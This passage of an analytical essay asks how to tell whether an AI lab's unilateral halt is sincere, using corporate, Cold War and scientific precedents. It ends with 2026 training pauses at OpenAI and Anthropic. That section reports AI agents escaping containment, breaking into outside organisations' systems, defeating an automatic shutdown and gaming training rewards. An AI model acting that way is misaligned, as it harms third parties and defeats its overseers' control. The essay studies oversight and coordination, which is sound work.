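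Parloff did admit to one cynical thought. The March announcement came out the evening before a European court ruled on Google's advertising business, and it pushed that ruling off the front pages. Large companies nearly always have bad news on the way, so a sceptic can find a coincidence like this for almost any halt.

The view that Google's exit from China was an excuse for losing seems to have strengthened over time. *China's Baidu expands as Google contracts* (2010), published that December, reported that Google had been steadily gaining share when the year began. Caixin Global's *Baidu Dares Google to Tread on Its Turf Again* (2018) described Google as losing share rapidly when it left. In a statement that year, reproduced in Quartz's *Chinese search giant Baidu warns Google*, Baidu also said that Google left as its share declined and Baidu's passed 70%. But Baidu reached 70% only in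 the second quarter of 2010, after Google had started sending users to Hong Kong. Google's share of search revenue fell from 30.9% to 24.2% in that quarter. So at least part of the decline that people later gave as the reason for leaving was a result of leaving. Any lab that halts AI development will fall behind afterwards, and its rivals will have a strong incentive to present that decline as the reason it halted.

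In 2018 journalists reported that Google had secretly developed a new censored search engine for China. Google told the US Senate in 2019 that it had ended the project. This is some evidence that its objection to censorship was never very deep, but it is weak evidence about 2010 because the company had a different chief executive by 2018.

### Three other withdrawals

IBM had a much smaller business to lose. In June 2020, two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). Amazon, Microsoft and Google held most of the market (Route Fifty, *IBM bows out of facial recognition market*, 2020). Security Boulevard's *IBM Jumps on BLM Bus, Drops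 Failing Facial Biz* (2020) implied in its headline that the halt was an excuse for leaving a failing business, and quoted a news report that the business hadn't brought in significant revenue.

Law Society of Ireland's *IBM pledge to shelve facial-rec tech over bias concerns* (2020) reports that the campaign group Privacy International called IBM's stance cynical and the term "general-purpose" in the company's pledge ambiguous. The ambiguity mattered in 2023, when IBM took on a contract worth about $70 million to build the British government a biometrics system that included facial recognition. IBM maintained that this was consistent with its 2020 pledge.

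IBM's motive may have mattered less than the timing. The philosopher Evan Selinger told Consumer Reports that people could question how much money IBM was giving up, but that its exit clearly pressured others to do better. Two days after IBM's letter, Amazon suspended police use of its own facial recognition software for a year. But both companies were also under pressure from the protests, so it's hard to say how much IBM influenced Amazon's decision.

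OpenAI's delays to its open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, drew a kinder response. On 12 July 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the company needed time for more safety tests and didn't know how long they would take. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* approved of the delay, and 75% of the readers who answered its poll said AI companies should delay launches to focus on safety. Those readers chose to take part, so the poll shows only that some people were sympathetic.

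There were some grounds for suspicion about OpenAI's delay of its open-weight model. It was the second delay, and Altman had explained the first by saying that his researchers had done something unexpected and amazing. A Chinese company, Moonshot AI, had also just released a strong open-weight model. But the stated reason was sensible, because a company can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI released the model about three and a half weeks later, along with a paper on how dangerous the company had been able to make it by deliberately training it for misuse. OpenAI wouldn't have needed to produce that paper if the stated reason had been just an excuse. It also lost very little by waiting, because it was going to give the model away.

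CVS, an American pharmacy chain, is a useful contrast because it gave up something that was making money. In February 2014 it announced that it would stop selling tobacco, at a cost of about $2 billion a year in sales. Nobody could plausibly say that it was making an excuse for failing to sell cigarettes. Sceptics could still suspect a selfish motive, because CVS was expanding its clinics and its work with insurers, for which cigarettes were an embarrassment, and it renamed itself CVS Health later that year.

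The sums were small in all these cases. Even CVS gave up less than 2% of its revenue. One reader of Dickens's post looked for a company that had closed for comparable reasons and found none. The nearest example was Patagonia, a clothing company whose owners gave almost all of its stock to a climate nonprofit in 2022, but it kept selling clothes. These precedents are therefore a decent guide to how people would treat a delayed release or a discontinued product, but a poor guide to how they'd treat a frontier lab that closed.

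### "Too dangerous to release" as advertising

When a lab holds back a model, some people suspect it of advertising a strong model rather than hiding a weak one. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually coherent text, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce spam and fake news. Some researchers accused the company of trying to generate hype. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two graduate students had published a replica of similar size.

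GPT-2 looks harmless now, so it has become a standard example for people who think such warnings are marketing. The case shows that OpenAI overestimated the danger, or at least that the danger didn't materialise, but not that the company was insincere. OpenAI described its decision to withhold the model as an experiment at the time, and a company that wants to practise withholding models might reasonably start before it is sure it needs to.

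The case for seeing Claude Mythos Preview as dangerous was stronger, because it had found software flaws, and so was the case for seeing its restricted release as advertising, because Anthropic's valuation had risen. Anthropic gave selected partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing. The University of Maryland describes the programme's aim as letting defenders get ahead before less careful developers had models with the same abilities. That is a real safety benefit, but the programme also gave access to some of the world's largest software buyers. Because the restricted release served both purposes, examining it more closely won't show which mattered more.

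Other labs have started to do the same. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), a notice of a TIME article, mentions restricted access to GPT-Rosalind as well as Mythos. As restrictions become routine, they should impress customers less, and outsiders will be less able to infer from them how worried a particular lab is.

It makes much more sense to suspect a lab of advertising when it withholds a model than when it halts training, because it can still sell the withheld model later. A lab that closes has nothing left to promote, but its competitors do. One of Dickens's commenters imagined a rival chief executive announcing the next day that AI had become so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and urging investors to fund his own company, which had a new safety technique.

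### Giving in to the government

A halt could also look like a surrender. Another of Dickens's readers worried that Anthropic had already missed its chance to shut down convincingly, because people might now think that the White House had set out to destroy the company and that the company was giving up. Someone replied that this effect would mostly fade if Anthropic waited a couple of months, until the story was no longer in the news. The answer was that the conflict might well continue until the White House succeeded, or at least until the company's survival was visibly in doubt.

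If a company waited to stop until its business was secure again, the halt would look less like an excuse for losing, because the company would be giving up more. But people would then ask why, if the danger was serious enough to justify closing the company, it had spent months building more powerful models while it waited for better publicity.

Whether a halt looks like surrender depends heavily on what the pressure was pushing the company to do. Google was under pressure from Beijing in 2010 and could have relieved it by continuing to censor its results. It did more than the pressure required, so surrender is a poor explanation. If Anthropic halted during a dispute with Washington, it would be useful to ask whether it could have ended the dispute by giving up less, for example by accepting the government's terms for using its models. If so, the halt needs further explanation, and principle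 is a good candidate. If officials had been about to cut off its customers or its chips whatever it did, the pressure might be enough to explain the halt.

Officials may also want a lab to keep going. Some of Dickens's commenters expected the US government to demand a closing lab's models and chips, or pass them to another military contractor. A lab that halted despite such a threat would have a stronger claim to sincerity than one that faced no pressure to continue.

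### Telling the explanations apart

The table sets out what outsiders should expect to find if each explanation is the main one.

| Evidence | Excuse | Advertising | Pressure | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | Disappointing | Impressive | Could be either | Could be either, but with alarming test results |
| What came just before the halt | A failed training run or funding round | Preparations for a launch or share sale | A threat or an order | A specific finding about danger |
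| What the lab goes on selling | Whatever still makes money | Access to the model it calls dangerous | Whatever the government allows | Nothing that depends on the danger |
| When the lab resumes | When it thinks it can catch up | When the publicity has peaked | When the pressure lifts | When it has dealt with the danger it described |

None of this is conclusive by itself. A disappointing model can still be dangerous, and a lab preparing for a share sale can still discover something frightening. Being behind is particularly ambiguous, because a lab that tests its models for longer and cancels risky training runs will tend to fall behind. Observers should find out why a lab was losing before they hold that against it.

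A lab may also halt from a combination of motives, none of which would have been enough alone. Like Google in the example above, a worried lab might keep going while it is ahead and stop once a weak model leaves it with less to lose by halting. Critics can then be right that the lab would have carried on with a better model, even though the founders are also right that they would have carried on if they hadn't been worried. The halt would show governments and rivals that the lab's leaders took the danger seriously, though not seriously enough to give up a winning position.

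The best evidence in the table is when the lab resumes, but that comes too late for anyone who has to respond in the first few weeks. Evidence from before the halt is available sooner, but the lab controls most of the records. To address this, the lab could tell an outside auditor, before a training run begins, which test results would make it stop and how well it expects the model to perform. If it then halts, the auditor can report within days whether the model had performed worse than expected, whether any of those test results had appeared, and which happened first.

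## Why a lab would stop alone, and whether others follow

Suppose an auditor confirms that a lab was ahead when it stopped, that its latest model was good, and that no government had threatened it. People could still doubt that it stopped for safety, because stopping alone looks like a poor way to make anyone safer.

### The argument from missing coordination

The doubt that one of Dickens's readers raised about coordination rests on an argument with two premises:

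1. If the labs can agree on a joint halt, a lab that cares about safety should stay in the race and bargain for one.
2. If they can't agree, a lone halt buys little safety, because the others will carry on.

Either way, safety seems a poor reason to stop alone, so observers look for another.

The argument for staying in the race to bargain is that a lab can offer to stop if its rivals do. A lab that has already stopped has nothing more to offer, unless it can threaten to start again. But staying also weakens the lab's position, because people keep asking why it is building the thing it warns about.

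The claim that a lone halt adds little safety is less secure. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, one team's departure could lower the risk a lot, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on which team left and what the teams knew about one another.

Another problem with both premises is that they make a joint halt either possible or impossible, whatever the lab does, when in practice it has some probability that a lone halt might change. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if everyone races and 5% if everyone stops, and that bargaining has a 10% chance of producing a joint halt. The overall risk is then 18.5%. Suppose also that if the lab stops and nobody follows, the risk rises to 21%, because a careful developer has left. If there is a 25% chance that the others follow, the overall risk after a lone halt is 17%, so stopping is safer. With these figures, stopping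 alone is safer than bargaining whenever the chance that the others follow is above about 16%.

So a lab could reasonably stop alone even if it expected nobody to follow. It only has to think that halting would raise the chance of a joint halt somewhat more than arguing for one would. But outsiders can't see what probabilities the lab had in mind, and many will guess they were low. The lab therefore needs a better explanation of why it acted alone, and it could give at least four.

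### Four reasons to stop anyway

A lab might believe that building the technology is wrong whatever anyone else does. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who can get a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to someone who would do it with more zeal. Williams thought George could still be right to refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they do themselves. A lab that reasons like George isn't stopping to lower the overall risk, so neither premise matters to it.

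People who refuse in this way do get suspected of other motives. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up on building one. The project went on without him, and security officers at Los Alamos produced a thick file suggesting that he was a Soviet spy.

If a lab wants people to believe it stopped on principle, it should apply the principle consistently. It shouldn't, for example, sell its research to a rival or keep shares in one. It also has to explain why the work was acceptable last year, perhaps by pointing to a limit it had written down in advance and has now reached. Even if people believe the lab stopped on principle, that isn't evidence that coordination is possible.

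Another of Dickens's readers thought a company might sacrifice itself to create a focal point for the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling made focal points famous by asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if they hadn't agreed on a time or place. Many picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. Labs that would all like to stop may similarly be unsure when to stop and at what model size, and one lab's halt could settle both questions.

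A lab that stops alone can be a focal point for others only if they want to stop, as in an assurance game. It should also choose a halt that rivals would be willing to copy. Closing the company is a bad choice because no rival will want to do the same. Observers should expect the lab to set a precise limit, a start date and terms for resuming, and to openly invite others to join. It would help if rivals confirmed that the lab had told them beforehand.

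A lab may also have discovered a danger that its rivals don't know about. Even if it was right to bargain with them until then, it might now be right to stop at once, because negotiating could take longer than it can safely wait. States sometimes act alone for this reason. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, compared three unilateral steps from the Cold War and found that governments often took them when a problem needed an immediate response or when joint action was out of reach.

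A lab that stopped because of a discovery would probably do so at an inconvenient time, in the middle of a training run and with contracts unfulfilled, and would stop using the dangerous model internally too. A halt that begins right after a major release suggests another reason. The lab should also tell its rivals what it found within days, since the discovery could change their minds about racing. If it keeps the finding to itself for months, observers can fairly question whether the finding was too urgent for the lab to negotiate a joint halt first.

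Finally, the lab may have tried to arrange a joint halt and failed. This is easy to claim, so observers would want dated proposals, the replies, and ideally a third party who saw both. They would also want to check the terms, because a lab can write an offer it knows its rivals will reject.

On 10 June 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev wrote privately to President Reagan, proposing that both countries stop testing nuclear weapons. On 28 July, less than seven weeks later, he declared that the Soviet Union would stop by itself. Bidgood and Revill report that Reagan's administration saw the move as propaganda, although Gorbachev had proposed a joint halt first. Jack Matlock, later the American ambassador in Moscow, explained that Gorbachev had announced the halt publicly at almost the same time as he conveyed it officially, which was "typical Soviet procedure when no agreement is expected".

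A failed negotiation also explains only why the lab acted alone. The lab still needs a reason to stop when it could have kept racing like everyone else, whether a principle, a discovery or some hope that others will follow.

### Small steps that invite an answer

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a method for getting others to follow. He had in mind two hostile powers, each waiting for the other to make the first concession, and he called the method graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

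One side announces a small conciliatory step in advance, describes it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form. If the other side responds, the next step can be riskier. If it doesn't, the first side still keeps taking steps for a considerable time. The steps should come from different areas, such as trade, science and weapons, and the other side shouldn't be able to predict them. Osgood called the process "more like courtship than marriage", in a passage that Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) reprinted.

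The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each step should also be small and reversible enough not to endanger the side taking it. This conflicts with signalling theory, because even an insincere government could easily take such a step. Bidgood and Revill advise nearly the opposite, choosing measures that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Osgood relied on persistence to make small steps convincing, since a government that only wanted a headline would have little reason to take a fifth step after four had gone unanswered.

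In an earlier article on GRIT, Bidgood noted the political scientist Nicholas Wheeler's criticism that the method can't ensure that the other side will stay trustworthy as the stakes rise. Two labs could trade month-long delays for a year, and one could still cheat when the next training run looked likely to win the race.

A pause can be one step in such a sequence. A lab might delay a release, then share a safety method, then keep its next model no larger than the last, each time inviting a response. Closing the company doesn't fit the sequence, because the lab would then have no further step to offer.

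People often cite President Kennedy's example as proof that GRIT works. On 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within eight weeks of the speech, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which allowed tests only underground.

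It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The Belfer Center describes him as familiar with Osgood's book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift from a man in Michigan. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he hadn't heard of GRIT until many years later and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister before the speech. Russia Matters says the two sides also consulted informally before each of the steps that followed. Kennedy's public gesture seems to have sped up a negotiation that he and Khrushchev already wanted.

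### Five halts by governments

The table compares Kennedy's announcement with four other cases in which one superpower stopped or cut something first.

| First move | Timing | Cost to the side that moved | Verification | The rival's reading | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1958 | Just after an intense series of tests | Unclear | None at first | Propaganda | A joint pause from November 1958 to September 1961 |
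| American pledge on atmospheric tests, 1963 | After private messages between the leaders | Low, since underground tests continued | Possible from a distance | Welcome | A treaty in eight weeks |
| American renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | After a review had found little military use for them | Low | Public destruction of stocks, but no agreed inspections | Diplomats responded, but the military disbelieved it | A treaty in 1972, and a secret Soviet programme |
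| Soviet halt to nuclear tests, 1985 | During an American weapons build-up | 19 months without tests | Inspections offered four months later | Propaganda | No American halt, but talks from 1986 |
| American nuclear cuts, 1991 | After both build-ups had ended | Cancelled weapons, but money saved | None agreed | Mostly sincere | Soviet cuts in eight days |

The 1958 case shows that a government can join a halt without believing in it. In *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1958) complained that the Soviet Union had just finished tests "of unprecedented intensity" and had reserved the right to resume if the United States went ahead with tests it had already announced. The Press' *Nuclear Test Ban* (1958) reported that his officials had recently considered declaring a halt before Moscow did, but had decided against doing it merely for propaganda.

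Less than five months after the Soviet announcement, Eisenhower agreed to stop testing. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) quotes a memorandum in which Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that America's insistence on testing was making it look militaristic and shielding the Soviet Union from pressure. Eisenhower had also offered technical talks, and that summer's conference of experts had concluded that monitoring stations could detect most tests. Public pressure and a plausible way to check compliance made the halt possible without trust between the two countries.

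Gorbachev put similar pressure on Reagan in 1985 and failed. One likely reason is that Reagan and Eisenhower had different ideas about who was ahead. Eisenhower's science adviser told him that the United States led in nuclear technology and would benefit from a pause, although the Defense Department disagreed. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a mutual halt would prevent the United States from catching up.

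If the same holds for labs, the halts that people find most sincere may be the hardest for rivals to join. A leader that stops gives up a lot, but a joint halt would keep its rivals behind. When a laggard stops, people suspect an excuse, yet the leader could join with little sacrifice and keep its lead. Two cases are weak evidence for such a rule, but Bidgood and Revill also conclude that others are more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at similar stages of building up their weapons, as they were in 1991.

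The joint pause of 1958 also prompted a rush of nuclear tests before it began. Eisenhower had already enlarged that summer's test series in case he decided to stop. The Soviet Union, whose own halt had lapsed, carried out 17 tests in September and October and two more in early November. Labs that expected a joint halt might likewise hurry to finish their largest training runs.

Doubts about cheating undermined the pause. American data from the last tests suggested that underground explosions of up to 20 kilotons could go undetected, when experts had thought the limit was about 5. Burr and Montford note that the higher estimate turned out to be wrong, but by then the United States was demanding inspections that the Soviet Union wouldn't accept. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, amid a crisis over Berlin.

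The Reagan administration rejected Gorbachev's testing halt partly because the Soviets had broken the earlier pause with some 40 explosions in a few weeks, according to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1985). An AI lab that resumed abruptly could likewise make people doubt later halts by other labs.

Gorbachev made his halt more credible over time. That December he offered to let American inspectors investigate suspected cheating, and the administration suddenly began listening, according to Time, though it still refused to stop testing. He extended the halt repeatedly while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. FBIS (1986), a US government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, suggested that the extensions puzzled the Soviet public and that Gorbachev might face domestic pressure to resume. He resumed testing in February 1987, after another American test.

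By then the two governments had begun expert talks on testing, which helped lead to joint measurements of test explosions in 1988 and the ratification of two older treaties in 1990. When Gorbachev declared another one-year halt in 1991, members of Congress responded with a bill to suspend American tests. It became law in October 1992, and the United States has kept to a moratorium since. So one could say that the United States followed, but seven years late and after the Cold War had ended. A lab that stopped alone in 2026 could hardly count on having seven years to wait for others to follow.

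The renunciation of biological weapons produced a treaty, but its outcome was much worse. President Nixon gave up the weapons just as the 25-year American programme had come to fruition, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. His advisers considered them slow, unreliable and largely unnecessary for a country with nuclear weapons. The United States publicised the destruction of its stocks and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility.

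Soviet diplomats soon moved towards the American position, and both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. However, Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that the weapons experts Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas found the Soviet Union had increased its anthrax production because it falsely believed the United States was doing the same. A Russian scholar told Western researchers that the Soviet military wouldn't have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. American intelligence had reportedly added to this distrust by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret programme.

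Rival labs could agree to a pause and keep training in secret, especially if they thought the lab that stopped first was secretly training too.

The fast Soviet response in 1991 had several causes that are hard to separate. Soviet hardliners had attempted a coup that August, and President George H. W. Bush was worried about who controlled the Soviet arsenal. On 27 September he announced that the United States would withdraw or destroy most of its short-range nuclear weapons, whether or not Moscow reciprocated. An American diplomat had briefed Gorbachev that morning, and Bush telephoned him before going on television. On 5 October Gorbachev answered with a long list of Soviet cuts.

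Some of Gorbachev's officials doubted that Bush was sincere. But the Soviet economy was failing, and the cuts would save money. Bush wanted savings too. Both leaders had also come to regard the weapons they were giving up as a burden, but AI labs and their investors don't see their next models that way.

### Scientists who stopped together

Biologists have twice paused their own research, and one of these pauses began with a single scientist stopping alone. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Another scientist phoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

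Three years later Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to join them in pausing certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause seems to have held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

People had little reason to ask whether Berg had stopped because he was losing. He gave up one experiment, kept his laboratory and could study other things. The signers of the 1974 letter included leading researchers in the field, so the restriction they asked others to accept would limit their own work at least as much. Government agencies also paid for much of the research and could later write the rules into their grants.

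The influenza pause was voluntary, but the researchers were under more outside pressure. In 2011 two research teams had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread between ferrets through the air, and critics feared an accident or a deliberate release. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In their announcement they defended the research as important and safe, and said the pause would allow time to explain its benefits and for governments and others to discuss it.

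The two teams had also finished their main experiments before the pause, just as the Soviet Union had finished its early 1958 tests before halting. In both cases, stopping was less of a sacrifice and the motive was easier to question. The pause still delayed further experiments and gave governments time to write rules, so it was useful even to people who thought its main purpose was to calm the critics.

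### What rivals would do with the gap

None of these scientists or governments had customers who could leave. A halted lab's rival could claim the next day to have a safer method, as one of Dickens's commenters imagined, and take its customers. The claim wouldn't need to be true, because few customers could check it. Another commenter expected that if the halt left a gap in the market, enough people would consider the danger a delusion to start a dozen new companies.

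How much a lab slows frontier development by stopping alone depends on how much of its work moves to rivals. Suppose the lab did a quarter of all frontier development. If rivals take over four fifths of that work by hiring its researchers, renting its computers and winning its customers, total development falls by 5%. If they take over half, it falls by 12.5%.

The lab can influence that share. A freeze like the one Aleksei Khvostov proposed in a comment on Dickens's post would probably leave less for rivals to take than a closure, because it gives customers and researchers less reason to leave. Another commenter argued that few people understand how to build these systems, so if Anthropic's researchers refused to work on more capable models, that alone would meaningfully slow development. This is plausible, but it depends on the researchers agreeing with the halt, and rivals could offer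 them a lot of money.

The lab could also make false advertising harder. If it publishes a test that its own model failed, customers and regulators can ask a rival to run the same test. If the rival passes because it has solved the problem, everyone is better off, and the halted lab could adopt the solution and resume.

The halted lab's influence would be harder to replace. The remaining labs would be less worried about AI's risks, on average, than the whole group was before the halt, and they would advise governments and set the industry's habits. This is a good objection to a halt that only removes the most cautious company from these discussions.

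The usual reply is that one dramatic departure can change politics, so that the remaining labs no longer decide whether development continues. There is some precedent among individuals. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

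Hinton's departure helped make the subject respectable, but ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and politicians were already paying attention. No leading lab stopped because of him. A company that gave up its business would attract far more notice than one scientist, but it would also frighten investors and pension funds, and that might turn politicians against it.

Political openings also close. Clinton St. Quarterly, drawing on the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, describes how the thaw of 1963 had stalled by that autumn. Hopes for further agreements had risen higher than the administration wanted, West Germany was objecting, and an election was approaching. One of Dickens's readers thought a shutdown was unlikely to have a critical effect unless people could already see other signs of danger. That seems right, since Kennedy's speech came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. A lab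 that stopped soon after a serious accident would have a better chance of changing the law than one that stopped in a quiet year.

### How a lab differs from a state or a scientist

The governments in these cases gave up very little of their power. The Soviet Union stopped testing but kept thousands of warheads, so a delay in its next design did not leave it open to invasion. But a lab's models go out of date within months. If it remains halted while others continue, it loses the income that pays for its other work, including safety research. Osgood's advice to continue a unilateral step even when the other side doesn't respond is therefore much harder for a lab to follow.

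A head of government can also order a halt without asking shareholders, but a lab's managers may not be able to once the company is public. Dickens's readers wondered whether investors would agree to a halt, whether employees might together take over the company, and whether another company might buy it. One suggested that a lab preparing to sell shares should first write the option of shutting down into its rules. Such a clause would be easy to adopt and therefore weak evidence of good faith, but it would make it much harder for managers to say later that their investors wouldn't let them stop.

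An AI halt also requires persuading more parties. McDonnell advises governments to keep the number of countries in a negotiation small, and the nuclear cases mostly involved two. Several AI labs in at least two countries are now close enough to the frontier to spoil a halt. Governments could also detect large nuclear explosions from thousands of kilometres away, but they have no equivalent way to detect a training run.

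Labs have one advantage the superpowers lacked: a government above them. Reagan could ignore Gorbachev because nobody could make him stop testing. But if an American lab that halts persuades Congress, the law can stop its American competitors, including those that still think it was making excuses. Chinese labs would be outside that law, so the United States would still have to negotiate with China.

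## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training twice and Anthropic once, although both had customers, investors and close rivals. Each pause followed accidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised. Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and is rewarded for good results.

| | OpenAI, summer | Anthropic, summer | OpenAI, September |
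|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | "Several weeks" | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October |
| What stopped | Some reinforcement learning | Higher-risk reinforcement learning and some security tests | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models |
| What continued | Smaller training runs, other research, all products | Other training, all products | All products |
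| When the public learned of it | 18 August | 31 August | 25 September |

### What OpenAI stopped in the summer

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents escaped in July and attacked Hugging Face's systems. The company immediately stopped running frontier models on its research computers in any job that could execute code or might reach the internet, then reviewed the jobs one at a time. By 30 July, Sam Altman had said the accident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

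OpenAI had another reason to slow down on 7 August, when it announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the escape. Its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy from 2023, required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

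OpenAI gave the fullest account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the new safeguards, and many jobs involving Astra were waiting for more secure computers. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and product work continued. Altman wrote on X that the entire field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

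OpenAI didn't say which two weeks it meant. The Guardian asked when the slowdown began and when it would end but got no answer, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ* (2026). OpenAI's statement described the two weeks in the past tense, so they were probably already over and it was too late for a rival to join.

The pause was also less spontaneous than Altman's wording suggests. Forlini notes that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the critical threshold, so the company was keeping a promise, six months after Anthropic had withdrawn a similar one. OpenAI could have avoided pausing by deciding that Astra fell just short of the threshold, a temptation Williams and Freund saw in Anthropic's old policy. It deserves some credit for admitting instead that it couldn't be sure. But it was rewriting the framework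 at the same time, so outsiders couldn't tell what the promise would require next time.

### What Anthropic stopped without saying so

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a long risk report. The company said it wouldn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. One observer told Axios that if Anthropic didn't commit to an internal pause while others slowed down, it would probably be the first to reach artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

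In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks that summer. During security tests, its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, and one had taken unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic had also stopped outside security tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the post, but some high-risk tasks were still on hold until they had a manual review or better monitoring.

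Anthropic gave no dates for the training pause either. If "several weeks" means at least three, and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, the pause must have begun by about 10 August. Anthropic was therefore very probably pausing some training on the day it said that no pause was necessary. These positions are compatible because the risk report was about whether the models' growing abilities called for a pause, while the company stopped the training to fix weak containment and monitoring. Still, anyone who compared the two labs in mid-August, as Axios did when it described OpenAI as blinking first, lacked important information.

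Publicity probably did not motivate Anthropic's pause, since the company initially kept quiet about it, as it had about the delayed release of Claude. Publicity could have motivated the later disclosure, which came after OpenAI had received some praise for pausing.

The same post revealed earlier examples of restraint. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were adding tasks faster than they could check them. It found problems with more than 10% of the tasks and reinstated those only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped developing most new features.

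No public scandal had forced Anthropic to do this, so it is better evidence of caution than the summer pause. It isn't conclusive, because broken training tasks also make products worse, which gave Anthropic a commercial reason to act. Some observers got the order of events wrong. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) presented the reassignment of engineers as a remedy for the summer's accidents, but most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer.

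### OpenAI stops again

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to be closed, and an automatic shutdown failed to stop it. OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again as AI developed.

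Three days after announcing this pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

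A sceptic could find the timing of both announcements convenient. News of the pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on federal government websites, and news of the delay came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. OpenAI may have chosen a good moment to announce the pause, but if its dates are right, it didn't invent the pause for the occasion. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI later wrote it had resumed training 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September, five days before the disclosure about government websites.

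OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but didn't publish its account of the restart until 23 October. During the pause, it strengthened its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break through them. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions and a public record of the flaw, so outsiders can confirm that the testing found something real, but they have no comparable way to confirm that training had stopped.

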